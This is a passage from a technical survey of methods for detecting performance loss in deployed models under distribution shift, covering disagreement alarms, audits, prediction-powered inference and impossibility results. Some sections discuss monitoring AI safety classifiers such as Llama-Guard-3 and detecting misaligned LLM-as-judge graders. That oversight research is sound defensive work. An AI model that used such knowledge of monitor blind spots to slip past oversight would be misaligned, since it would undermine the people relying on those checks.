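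*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) uses disagreement to calculate a cautious upper limit on the error rate rather than an estimate of it.

Nguyen and colleagues use disagreement only to raise an alarm. Their method, D3M, works in three steps:

1. The system trains a model whose last layer produces a distribution of possible outputs for each case instead of a single output.
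2. It draws many batches of old cases. For each batch, it samples several alternative sets of predictions and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the model's usual predictions.
3. It does the same for a batch of new cases, and raises an alarm if the result is higher than, say, 90% of the old ones.

That setting allows false alarms on 10% of batches from unchanged data. With 50 new cases per batch, D3M detected the drop in accuracy in 99% of tests on tissue slides from different hospitals, 74% on a new collection of everyday images and 69% on heart-disease records from different hospitals. With 10 cases per batch, the detection rates were 89%, 40% and 38%. The heart-disease results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for batches of 50. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, did about as well overall, but it has to keep the training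 data and train more models during monitoring.

A test for false alarms used hospital records to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy over the following years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 did worse as the share of older patients grew, and D3M and all the methods compared with it detected this.

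Nguyen and colleagues also prove that an idealized version of D3M detects harmful changes, but the proof assumes that the rule assigning correct labels to inputs does not change, so it does not cover real drift. Even under input drift, the model can get worse without the highest disagreement rate rising, and the detection rate is then roughly the false alarm rate.

### Turning estimates into alarms

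An estimate that is off by several points is a poor guide to when to retrain, so recent methods add a statistical test. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) combines 12 measures of the model's certainty, such as its highest probability and the gap between its top two answers. A logistic regression, fitted on old labelled cases, converts these measures into a probability that each answer is right. The filter then averages the probabilities over the old data and over the new data, and tests whether accuracy has fallen by more than a margin m.

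The test starts by assuming that accuracy has fallen too far, and rates the model suitable only if the data contradict this. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive". A model therefore can't pass just because the sample was too small to show a problem.

The filter was tested in nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images with m set to zero. The model's accuracy fell by more than 3 points in about 8,400 of them, and the filter never passed the model in those cases. It made a few mistakes on smaller drops. This is impressive, but the experiments are far from independent because they reuse the same 46 batches of images and three trained models in different combinations.

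The filter's guarantee requires calibration on the new data, or at least a known calibration error. Let Δ_old and Δ_new be the amounts by which the filter overestimates accuracy on old and new data. The corrected margin is

m′ = m + Δ_old − Δ_new.

If the user will tolerate a 5-point drop in accuracy and the filter overestimates accuracy by 4 points on new data only, the filter should allow an estimated drop of only 1 point. To measure Δ_new, Pouget and colleagues suggest occasionally labelling a small sample of new cases.

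In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each case. These predictions are usually too poor to rely on as exact estimates, but they may still separate the worst cases from the rest. The researchers therefore use old labelled data to choose two thresholds, one for true error and one for predicted error. At most 20% of the cases above the predicted-error threshold may have a true error below the true-error threshold. Among the pairs of thresholds that meet this condition, the researchers choose the pair that catches the most high-error cases.

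The system tracks the share of cases above the predicted threshold. Suppose this was 12% on old data, of which 10 points were truly high errors and 2 were false. If the share rises to 20%, the system subtracts the 2 false points and, say, 3 more for sampling error, which leaves 15%. It raises an alarm if this is higher than the old 10% plus a separate allowance for sampling error. The allowances come from confidence sequences, which are confidence intervals that stay valid however often the user checks them. The bank could therefore test after every payment without the corrections that daily Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests need.

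The false alarm guarantee assumes that the false share, 2 points in this example, doesn't grow. There is no matching guarantee that the system will detect harm. If thieves move to purchases that the second model classifies as safe, the tracked share stays the same.

Amoukou and colleagues compared this detector with one that tracks the average predicted error. On artificial shifts in four datasets, their detector caught 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The other caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. But they scored each detector against a version of itself that used the true errors. This made 2,971 of the 7,273 shifts harmful for their detector and 1,218 for the other, so the two detectors' results are based on different sets of shifts.

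The census test applied the same standard to both detectors. For each US state, they trained a model on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, and applied it to the other states' data from 2014 to 2018. Their detector caught 48% of harmful shifts with 1.9% false alarms, while the other caught 1% with 19% false alarms. Any rise in error counted as harmful, however small, so some of the missed shifts probably did little damage.

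Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, apply the idea to safety classifiers, which block chatbot prompts and responses that break the operator's policy. Small models called probes use the classifier's internal state to estimate the probability that each verdict is wrong. "Safe" and "unsafe" verdicts have separate probes because they fail in opposite ways. The probe for "safe" verdicts may detect harmful content that the classifier lets through, which a count of blocked messages would miss.

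To test this, they gradually mixed ten kinds of harmful content, all absent from the probes' training data, into the traffic of the classifier Llama-Guard-3. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new content made up 11.5% of traffic. The policy stayed the same throughout, so the experiment tested new kinds of input but not a change in how content should be classified. Repair also required labels, and updating the probes with a limited labelling budget kept the system at its earlier standard in 79 of 100 episodes.

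### What disagreement can prove without assumptions

All these estimates depend on something staying the same. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) examines what can be deduced from judges' answers alone. The judges may be people, classifiers or language models that grade other models' work, as long as they choose from a fixed list of answers.

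Suppose two judges mark the same ten answers as right or wrong. Judge A marks nine right, and judge B marks two right, so they disagree on at least seven answers. One of them is mistaken in each disagreement, so they make at least seven mistakes between them, and at least one judge makes four or more. We therefore know, without having any of the correct marks, that at least one judge is no more than 60% accurate.

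Corrada-Emmanuel usually sets a stricter requirement, that each judge reach a given accuracy on every class. Suppose both must be at least 60% accurate on the answers that are truly right and on those that are truly wrong. Judge B marked only two answers right, so B can meet the requirement only if at most three are truly right. Judge A marked only one wrong, so A can meet it only if at most one is truly wrong, which means at least nine are truly right. These conditions can't both hold, so at least one judge fails. The counts don't determine which, because B fails if nine answers are truly right and A fails if two are.

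The general method goes through every possible split of the cases among the classes and works out which scores each split allows, given the judges' answers. It raises an alarm if at least one judge must fall short of the required accuracy under every split. Corrada-Emmanuel applied it to 25 comparisons between chatbot responses, in which GPT-4 and a human panel each chose the first response, the second or a tie. There are 351 possible splits. For any required accuracy above 46%, the method could prove that at least one judge fell short. GPT-4's accuracy on ties was about 14%, so the method can leave much of a failure undetected.

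Comparing judges' answers case by case can reveal more than comparing their totals. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel imagines two judges who answer the same 20 questions. Each chooses the first response ten times and a tie ten times, but they disagree on every question. Their totals match, yet at least one of them must be wrong on ten or more questions.

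These alarms have no false positives, as long as the questions have correct answers. A bank could use the same logic to compare two fraud models. If the share of payments on which they disagree rises from 3% to 12%, at least one of them now has an error rate of 6% or more, regardless of how P(X) or P(Y|X) has changed. But agreement doesn't show that the models are accurate, because two models that miss the same new fraud set off no alarm, and language models used as judges may well share errors too.

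## The view that a small sample of labels must be bought

Some researchers conclude that no calculation on inputs and predictions can fully replace true labels. For example, comparing two fraud models won't reveal a mistake they share, but phoning a cardholder will. On this view, the operator has to pay for a few labels, and the open questions are which cases to label and how many.

One argument for this view is that a change that affects only the correct answers does not show up in unlabelled data. Another is that a useful sample can be small. With 1,000 randomly chosen labels, an operator can measure an accuracy of about 90% to within 2 percentage points, whether the stream has 100,000 cases a day or 500 million. At Sethi and Kantardzic's price for labelling tweets, 1,000 labels would cost $20.

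### Random audits and censored labels

Prati and de Faria, in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, describe the supply of labels with an observation mask. For case k at time t, the mask is

O_k(t) = 1 if k + Δ_k ≤ t and A_k = 1, and 0 otherwise,

where Δ_k is the delay and A_k is 1 if anyone ever seeks the label. A label is therefore usable only if someone sought it and its delay has passed. For a refused loan, A_k is 0, so waiting longer doesn't help.

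In a random audit, A_k is 1 with a fixed probability b, regardless of the case or the prediction, so the audited cases are an unbiased sample of the stream. If the model's decisions determine A_k, the labels are censored and the sample is biased, however large it grows.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 100 of them would default. The lender's model refuses 130 applicants, of whom 70 would have defaulted and 60 would have repaid. Its recall, the share of would-be defaulters it catches, is 70%. But the lender sees outcomes only for the 870 loans it grants. Thirty of these borrowers default, and the model approved them all, so its recall on the labelled cases is zero. Its accuracy on those cases is 840/870, or 96.6%, while its true accuracy is 91%. If the economy then recovers and most refused applicants become able to repay, the lender gets no labels that would show this.

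Suppose the lender grants a random 10% of the loans its model would refuse. This adds 13 labels, on average 7 defaults and 6 repayments. Each represents ten refused applicants, so the lender counts it ten times and estimates recall as 70/(70 + 30) = 70%, which is correct. This correction, called inverse-propensity weighting, requires the lender to know the probability that each applicant is selected, which is easy if the lender makes the selection itself. The cost is the loss on seven extra defaults per 1,000 applications, less the interest from the six loans that are repaid.

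### How long a window must be to include a rare class

If a class makes up a share p of the stream and auditors check a share b, each case has a probability pb of belonging to the class and getting an audit. The probability that m cases include no such case is (1 − pb)^m. The latest d cases don't count, because their labels have not arrived yet. To keep the probability of seeing no verified member of the class at or below δ, Prati and de Faria's rule requires a window of

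W ≥ d + ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − pb)).

Suppose labels arrive 10,000 cases late, the class makes up 1% of cases, auditors check 5% of cases, and the operator accepts a 5% chance of seeing none from that class. The second term is then about 3.0/0.0005, or 6,000, so the window has to cover about 16,000 cases.

Paying for more audits reduces only the second term. If auditors checked every case, that term would fall from 6,000 to about 300, but the window would still need more than 10,000 cases because of the delay.

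The rule also guarantees very little, because one verified case can't show how well the model handles the class. Measuring recall to within about 10 points takes around 100 verified members of the class, which at the same audit rate means 200,000 cases and 10,000 audits. If conditions change every 50,000 cases, that estimate averages over four different sets of conditions.

In a simulation by Prati and de Faria, with a delay of 25 cases, a window of 60 and audits of half the cases, the formula predicted that 41.2% of windows would have no verified member of the rare class, close to the measured 40.9%. But the formula assumes that cases arrive independently, and card frauds come in clusters. In a real set of payments, of which 0.17% were frauds, 38.1% of windows of 1,000 payments contained no fraud, whereas the formula gives 17.7%.

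### An interim estimate for missing labels

Prati and de Faria also propose counting cases that have no label yet, using the model's calibrated probabilities. If the model flags a payment and the calibrated probability of fraud is 0.7, the monitor adds 0.7 to the number of frauds caught and 0.3 to the number of false alarms. It replaces these fractions with the true outcome when the label arrives, and keeps them if no label ever comes.

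This applies the idea behind average confidence to the unlabelled cases only, and it also depends on calibration. The calibration uses labels that have already arrived, so it lags behind the stream. For refused loans, the calibration depends entirely on the audits.

A test on the card payments shows how much calibration matters. The researchers simulated a bank that gets labels for all approved payments and for a random 10% of flagged ones. When they filled in the missing labels with the model's raw scores, the estimated F1 score was 0.947. With calibrated probabilities, it was 0.011, close to the true value of 0.012. The raw-score estimate was too high because every missing label belonged to a payment that the model had flagged, so the raw scores mostly agreed with the flags.

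They then repeated the experiment 15 times and added a dataset of network attacks. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true value, in percentage points. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are frauds or attacks, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that the model does not flag.

| Data and measure | Labelled cases only | Weighted by audit probability | Interim estimate |
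|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud, recall, no delay | −42.6 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Card fraud, recall, average delay of 300 cases | −41.6 | −0.4 | −14.0 |
| Network attacks, recall, no delay | −23.5 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Network attacks, specificity, no delay | +3.6 | 0.0 | −7.4 |
| Network attacks, precision, no delay | −0.1 | −0.1 | −8.9 |

The interim estimate corrected recall well in two of the three rows and only partly in the third. Its estimates of precision and specificity were less accurate than those from the labelled cases alone. For precision, this is because the audits already gave a random sample of flagged cases, so the model's predictions could only add error.

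Weighting was more accurate in nearly every row, which suggests that an operator who controls the audit should usually prefer it. But these results come from a monitor that counted all past cases equally. When the monitor gave less weight to old payments, its memory held the equivalent of fewer than two frauds, and weighted recall was 29 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 41 points.

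The interim estimate can also be less accurate than recall from the labelled cases alone when the delay depends on the label. In a simulation where every label eventually arrived, but after 60 steps for positive cases and 5 for negative ones, recall from the labelled cases was almost exactly right, while the interim estimate was 5.5 points too high. The interim estimate's good results on synthetic streams are weaker evidence than they look, because the probabilities there came from a noisy version of the true answers rather than from a trained model.

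### Active learning with late labels

Random audits use most of their labels on cases the model already handles well. Active learning instead requests labels for the cases that should improve the model most, often those the model is least certain about. These labels give a poor estimate of accuracy, because hard cases make the model look worse than it is. The system may also never request a label for a new kind of fraud that the model confidently classifies as legitimate.

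Late labels make it harder to choose which cases to label. Parreira and Prati, in *Active Learning in Data Stream with Intermediate Latency*, point out that a label's value, as estimated when it is requested, may no longer hold when it arrives. In their setting, the expert also can't accept new requests while working on an earlier one, so the system stores recent cases and chooses one when the expert is free. One of their strategies divides the uncertainty of a case by the expected time to label it, but they warn that this could favour the class with the fastest labels and miss changes elsewhere.

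When an expert can accept several requests at once, the system may request labels for many nearly identical cases. Suppose the bank's model makes uncertain predictions for $300 payments at night. After the system requests a label for one of them, the predictions stay just as uncertain until the label arrives, so the next such payment looks equally worth labelling.

A method called forgetting and simulating addresses this for models that train on a sliding window of recent cases. To decide whether to request a label, it does the following:

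1. It works out when the label would arrive, and ignores any existing labels that will have left the window by then.
2. It fills in labels that the system has requested but not yet received, by drawing guesses from the predicted probabilities.
3. It calculates how valuable the new label would be under these conditions, and averages the result over several sets of guesses.

Tests on 12 streams used delays of up to 300 cases and a 500-case window. One selection rule, probabilistic active learning, ranked first of four without delay and last at long delays, behind random selection. With a delay of 200 cases, it kept requesting labels from one region of the inputs until the first of those labels arrived. By then, labels from another region had left the window, so it switched to that region and repeated the pattern there. It ranked first again when forgetting and simulating were added, but average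 ranks don't measure how much accuracy it gained.

The method needs to know the delay in advance. Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022), in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, found that a wrong assumption about the delay lowered accuracy by 0.87% on average, which is a modest loss. Their alternative, PRopagate, doesn't use the delay at all. It guesses each pending label by a vote among the three nearest labelled cases, giving each neighbour a weight of

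exp(−0.01 · (time difference)²).

A neighbour 10 steps away has a weight of 0.37 and one 20 steps away has 0.02, so the neighbour closest in time usually determines the result of the vote. With the same selection rules, PRopagate did better than forgetting and simulating, even when the older method used the correct expected delay.

Castellani and colleagues also vary the rate of label requests over time. After a drift alarm, the system requests labels at four times the normal rate for 143 steps and at half the normal rate for the next 857. If the normal rate is 5%, it requests about 29 labels in the first period and 21 in the second, the same total of 50 that a constant rate would give. The combined method came close to the accuracy of a model that received every label.

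The saving is impressive, but the experiments suited the method. In most of the streams, the researchers created a single drift by corrupting the most informative features, and a detector that monitors only inputs triggered the extra label requests. Real drift that left the inputs unchanged would not have triggered those requests. The researchers had tried error-based detectors on the requested labels, but these often missed the drift or detected it after the model had recovered. On one stream, ADWIN, one of these detectors, performed well only with more than 25% of the labels and delays under 200 steps.

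### Prediction-powered inference

A random audit gives trustworthy labels but few of them, while a second model can judge every case but makes mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. They use the audited cases to measure the second model's average mistake, and subtract it from that model's average over all the other cases:

estimate = (1/N) · Σ f(x̃_i) − (1/n) · Σ (f(x_j) − y_j).

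The first sum runs over N unlabelled cases and the second over n labelled ones. To estimate an error rate, let y be 1 if the deployed model was wrong and 0 if it was right, and let f be the second model's prediction of y.

Suppose a second model checks a bank's fraud model on 10,000 unlabelled payments and marks 8% of its answers as wrong. Investigators also check 400 random payments and find that the fraud model was wrong on 44, or 11%. On the same 400, the second model marked 24 of those errors and 4 correct answers as wrong, which gives an error rate of 28 in 400, or 7%. This is 4 points too low, so the corrected estimate for the stream is 8 + 4 = 12%.

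The 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(σ²_{f−y}/n + σ²_f/N),

where σ²_{f−y} is the variance of the second model's mistakes and σ²_f the variance of its verdicts. In this example the margin is 2.4 points, against 3.1 for the 400 labels alone. The bank would need about 640 labels to get the same precision without the second model.

The estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor, but it may be less precise than an estimate from the labels alone. If the second model were wrong on 12% of the payments, the margin in this example would be wider than 3.1 points. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the second model's verdicts by a number λ. At λ = 0 the formula uses only the labels, and at λ = 1 it is the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a suitable λ makes its variance no larger than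 that of the labels-only estimate.

A cheaper shortcut is to treat the second model's verdicts as true labels. In the example, this would give an incorrect error rate of 8% with a very narrow margin of error. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who plan a study this way will collect too few labels. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most systems that use language models as judges either take this shortcut or apply rule-of-thumb corrections.

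Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. This limit matters most for the strongest models, for which there may be no better judge.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) turns the method into a drift alarm. At each step, the monitor gets one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones and updates its estimate of the model's average error since deployment. It raises an alarm when a cautious lower bound on that average exceeds the old error by more than a set tolerance. The user chooses the maximum probability of ever raising a false alarm, which was 25% in most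 of the tests, and this limit holds however bad the second model is.

In a test with increasingly noisy images, the average error crossed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm around step 760, while a monitor that used only the labels raised one around step 800 and a label-free monitor never did. In a test with a language model answering questions, the error crossed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm around step 500, and the labels-only monitor around step 530. With one label per step, the second model therefore reduced the labels needed after the crossing from about 200 to 160 in the first test and from about 250 to 220 in the second. Better judges led to earlier alarms, on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with a small judge.

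Every label in these tests arrived immediately. Prediction-powered inference reduces the number of labels an operator needs, but it doesn't make them arrive sooner. Its correction assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, so if labels take five weeks, the bank has to combine March's labels with March's unlabelled payments, and the better estimate for March isn't available until April.

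### Rare harms and wrong labels

The $20 audit of tweets measures overall accuracy well, but it measures accuracy on hate speech poorly if only one tweet in a thousand contains any, because the 1,000 labelled tweets would include one example on average. For a harm that occurs once in a million cases, a 5% audit under Prati and de Faria's rule needs about 60 million cases, plus the delay, for a 95% chance of including at least one verified example.

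The usual remedy is to audit suspicious cases more often and weight the results accordingly. This works for harms that the model already flags as suspicious, but the others remain hard to measure. Suppose the bank approves 990,000 payments, of which 500 are frauds, and audits a random 0.1% of them by phone. About 60% of the time, the bank will find no fraud in its 990 calls and estimate that it missed none. If it finds one, it will estimate that it missed 1,000, because each audited payment represents 1,000 approved ones. The estimate is correct on average, but no single round of audits will produce one close to 500.

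Auditors' mistakes have a larger effect when the harm is rare. If 1% of payments are frauds and investigators wrongly mark 1% of honest payments as fraudulent, about half of the payments marked as fraud will be honest. Prediction-powered inference doesn't fix this, because it assumes the audited labels are correct. A second investigator could easily recheck every payment marked as fraud, since there are few of them. Finding the frauds that cardholders failed to recognise would mean rechecking all the payments marked as honest, and a second call to the same cardholder may well get the same answer.

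## Can a change in the inputs reveal a change in the right answers?

Operators would not need to buy labels if they could tell from unlabelled cases when the correct answers had changed. Label-free detectors, class trackers and most accuracy estimators rely on some form of the assumption that a change in the correct answers comes with a visible change in the inputs. People who want to monitor without labels and people who insist on audits disagree mainly about how often this assumption holds.

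Žliobaitė (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, asked when a change is detectable while the labels are still on their way. The answer depends on whether P(X), P(Y|X) or both have changed. Gomes and colleagues adapt the resulting table of four cases:

| | Real drift | No real drift |
|---|---|---|
| **P(X) changes** | Important and observable | Observable |
| **P(X) stays the same** | Important and unobservable | No drift |

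A change is "important" here if it affects the decision rule. If thieves switch to small supermarket purchases and this alters the mix of payments, the bank's case belongs in the top left cell. The December shopping season belongs in the top right, and the reader of property news who buys a house belongs in the bottom left.

A label-free detector can raise an alarm anywhere in the top row, but the alarm doesn't show whether real drift has occurred. Krempl and Spiliopoulou summarize Žliobaitė's analysis as showing that unlabelled data can reveal real drift only if the change in P(X) is related to the change in P(Y|X). Gomes and colleagues add that unlabelled cases also can't help train a classifier if P(X) carries no information about P(Y|X).

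### Why real drift alone is invisible

A short proof covers the bottom left cell, where P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not:

1. The deployed model is fixed, so its prediction and its confidence for a case depend only on that case's input. The same is true of any other fixed model, such as STUDD's student.
2. A label-free detector computes a statistic S from recent inputs and from the outputs of fixed models on those inputs. S is therefore a function of the inputs alone, S = g(X_1, …, X_n). Some detectors also use random numbers, but these don't depend on the labels.
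3. If the inputs have the same distribution as before, so does S.
4. The detector raises an alarm when S passes a threshold t. Therefore P(S > t after real drift) = P(S > t without drift), which is the false alarm rate.

The proof holds for any model, any number of cases and any amount of real drift, so collecting more unlabelled data doesn't help. But it requires the model to stay fixed, because a model that trains on labels from after the change will give different predictions, which a detector could pick up. The proof also requires the whole sequence of inputs to keep its distribution, including order and timing. If fraudulent payments look ordinary one at a time but start to arrive in bursts, a detector that records timing could still detect the change.

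In an extreme case, every correct answer can change while the inputs stay the same. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct answer is "yes" above 0.5, and the model has learned this rule perfectly. The rule then reverses, so that "yes" is correct below 0.5. Accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, but the distribution of inputs, the share of cases near the boundary and the disagreement between two copies of the model all stay the same. If the model's average confidence was 95%, it also stays the same, so an accuracy estimate based on it is too high by 95 percentage points.

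A detector that runs once a day at the 5% level will raise an alarm after 20 days on average, with or without the reversal. A single new label would reveal the problem, because this model had never been wrong before.

### What unlabelled data can't determine

Garg and colleagues prove a related result about estimating accuracy. Even someone who knows the exact old distribution of inputs and labels and the exact new distribution of inputs can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if these facts, together with assumptions about the shift, leave just one possible P(Y|X). Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier. The result still allows for estimates that rely on a special property of a particular classifier, such as calibration on the new data, but nobody can confirm that property without new labels.

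Garg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a change in the inputs that has two possible explanations. In a simpler version, a clinic's model diagnoses pneumonia in every patient with a fever. In the old data, half the patients had pneumonia. Of the patients with pneumonia, 90% had a fever, compared with 30% of the others, so the model was 80% accurate. The share of patients with a fever then rises from 60% to 72%.

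There may be an outbreak. If fever is as common as before among patients with pneumonia and among those without it, 70% of patients must now have pneumonia, and accuracy has risen to 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 84%. Or a nearby clinic may have started sending over its feverish patients. If pneumonia is as likely as before in patients with a fever (75%) and in those without one (12.5%), accuracy has fallen to 0.72 × 0.75 + 0.28 × 0.875 = 78.5%. The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases, so finding out which explanation is right requires other information.

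Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied training rather than monitoring. Their learner receives labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones, and has to produce a good classifier for the new ones. They consider three assumptions:

- The old and new inputs have similar distributions.
- Some classifier of the kind the learner can produce has a low error rate on both the old and the new data.
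- P(Y|X) is the same in both, so there is no real drift.

They prove that if either of the first two assumptions fails, the remaining two can't guarantee success for any algorithm. Ruling out real drift is therefore not enough. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that helps to explain why. The correct answer is "yes" when two numbers have the same sign, and the model can only separate the answers with a straight line. At first the first number is always negative, so the best rule is to answer "yes" when the second number is negative. Later the first number is always positive, and the old rule's accuracy again falls from 100% to 0%, even though the correct answer for every possible input has stayed the same. A label-free detector would detect the change in the inputs, but the old labels don't show that the rule should be reversed.

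Ben David and colleagues also examine importance weighting, the method LEVELIW uses. They construct pairs of tasks that look the same in the data available to the learner, but weighting greatly helps the classifier in one task and makes it dramatically worse in the other.

These worst-case results show that any guarantee needs assumptions. They don't show how often label-free methods fail in practice. But Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* describes settings in which unlabelled new cases provably help and most of the sample can be unlabelled. Even under strong assumptions, the number of cases required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, so the sample may have to be very large.

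### What a steady error rate can hide

Hinder and colleagues show that the error rate can mislead too, even when labels arrive promptly, because the error rate and the best model can each change without the other. Suppose defaults become harder to predict, so that even the best model's error rate rises from 10% to 20%, while its dividing line stays where it was. DDM would raise an alarm, and retraining would produce the same model again. Hinder and colleagues prove that a rise in errors is a sound reason to retrain if the lowest achievable error rate stays constant and the learning algorithm finds the best model when it has enough data.

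Real drift can even leave both the best model and its error rate unchanged. Suppose the inputs are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model can only answer "yes" above some threshold. The correct answer is "yes" above 0.5, except between 0.7 and 0.8. The best threshold is 0.5, with an error rate of 10%. If the exception moves to between 0.8 and 0.9, one case in five has a different correct answer, but the best threshold and its error rate stay the same. The model is now wrong about different cases, which in lending would mean different applicants.

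Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* that, for models of limited complexity, there are always some changes in the right answers that leave the best model and its number of mistakes the same. The proof works by counting. With eight possible inputs, for example, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A threshold can divide the inputs in only nine ways and make between zero and eight mistakes, so there are at most 81 combinations of threshold and number of mistakes. Some different rules must therefore share the same best threshold and number of mistakes.

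They also compare the two detection problems in general. Given enough data, one label-free method can detect any change in P(X), but no method can detect every change in P(Y|X), even with labels. Detecting real drift means testing whether the label still depends on the date once the input is known, and Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that no such test works for all distributions. Because exactly the same input rarely occurs twice, a test has to compare similar inputs and assume that they have similar correct answers.

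A random audit can measure the model's accuracy without this assumption, because measuring accuracy doesn't require comparing old and new cases. The assumption matters when the operator wants to know whether the rule itself has changed, and for which cases.

### How much of the damage comes from real drift?

How much these limits matter depends on what usually makes models worse. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the standard way to split a change in performance. Let Z_0(x) and Z_1(x) be the model's average loss on input x before and after the change, and let E_0 and E_1 be averages over the old and new inputs. The change in loss is then

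(E_1[Z_0] − E_0[Z_0]) + E_1[Z_1 − Z_0].

The bracketed difference is the part due to input drift, and the last term is the part due to real drift. Suppose 80% of the bank's payments were made in shops and 20% online, and its model had an error rate of 5% on shop payments and 20% on online payments. The overall error rate was 8%. Online payments then rise to 40% of the total, and the model's error rate on them rises to 30%, so the overall rate becomes 15%. With the new mix and the old error rates, it would have been 11%, so input drift accounts for 3 points of the increase and real drift for 4. The bank could have calculated the 3 points from old labels and new inputs, but it needs new labels to calculate the other 4.

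*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets, using 86,000 model configurations, and found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most prevalent. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion from 7,650 pairs of old and new data, drawn from three datasets on income, residential mobility and public health coverage. It also reports that changes in P(X) dominate in image data. People label images consistently, and an image usually contains everything needed to identify what it shows, whereas a table of facts about a person leaves out a lot.

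This is bad news for the bank and the lender, whose data come in tables. It also suggests that the best results for label-free accuracy estimates, which came largely from images, may not carry over to their data.

However, a label-free detector would probably have raised an alarm about most of the 7,650 shifts, because they were between places rather than periods, and two places usually differ in their populations as well as in P(Y|X). The findings therefore don't mean that most drift is invisible. These shifts belong in the top left cell of Žliobaitė's table, where the size of the visible change may reveal little about the damage. The two studies also share authors and a general approach, so they are not fully independent.

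Some evidence points the other way. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), on credit-risk models, cites earlier research that names differences between the training population and later applicants as a major cause of declining performance. This is a general judgement, not a measurement of how much of the decline those differences explain.

It is hard to count how often real drift occurs without a change in the inputs. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, point out that people who run real streams rarely know when drift happened. Researchers therefore rely heavily on synthetic data, or on real data into which they have inserted a change. In these experiments, they decide how often real drift comes with a change in the inputs.

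### Would recording more features help?

Defenders of label-free monitoring can reply that real drift usually has a cause, and that the cause would show up in the inputs if the system recorded enough about each case. Suppose 5% of borrowers with secure jobs default, compared with 25% of those with insecure jobs, and the lender doesn't record job security. If the share of applicants with insecure jobs rises from 20% to 60%, the default rate among otherwise identical applicants rises from 9% to 17%. To the lender, this is real drift. If the lender had recorded job security, P(Y|X) would have stayed the same and the change would have shown up in P(X).

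The tabular studies partly support this reply, because Zeng and colleagues attribute changes in P(Y|X) to missing variables and hidden confounders (unrecorded factors that affect both the inputs and the answer). *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) treats finding and recording a missing feature as one possible remedy when a model gets worse. Some real drift also changes the inputs already being recorded. Label shift usually does, so the method in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* can work without new labels.

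Yet a trace can be too small to use. In the card data that Prati and de Faria studied, 0.17% of payments were frauds. Suppose the thieves replace all of these with a new kind of fraud that the model never catches, while honest customers behave as before. The model's recall falls to zero, but the share of payments with any given property can change by at most 0.17 percentage points. For a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to detect a gap of that size at the 5% level, each window would need at least

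2 × (1.36/0.0017)² = 1.28 million payments.

A test sensitive enough to detect the change would also react to ordinary weekly variation. Monitoring clusters of payments separately, as ICD3 does, would make the change easier to detect but would require many more tests.

Recording more features has drawbacks. It can always turn drift into input drift, if only because the date can be one of the features. But a detector that used the date would raise an alarm every day, and the old labels would be no guide to the new answers, because no old case has today's date. Other features can cause a milder version of the same problem, since the more the lender records about each applicant, the fewer past applicants closely resemble a new one.

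Some changes in the right answers also have causes that would not appear in any description of the case. If a website changes its policy on which posts count as hate speech, the same posts get different labels. Thieves have a reason to make their payments match honest ones on whatever features they know the bank records.

Hinder and colleagues tested a label-free detector, ShapeDD, on streams that each had one change to both the inputs and the rule and four changes to the inputs alone. On average over six datasets, it raised an alarm at 87% of the changes that included real drift and at 64% of those that did not. It rarely raised one when nothing had changed. An alarm was therefore good evidence of some change but weak evidence of real drift, since it was only about 1.4 times as likely at a change with real drift as at one without. On the forest-cover data the two rates were almost equal,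 at 66% and 63%. The researchers inserted all the changes themselves and never changed the rule without also changing the inputs, so the experiment can't show how often natural drift is visible in the inputs.

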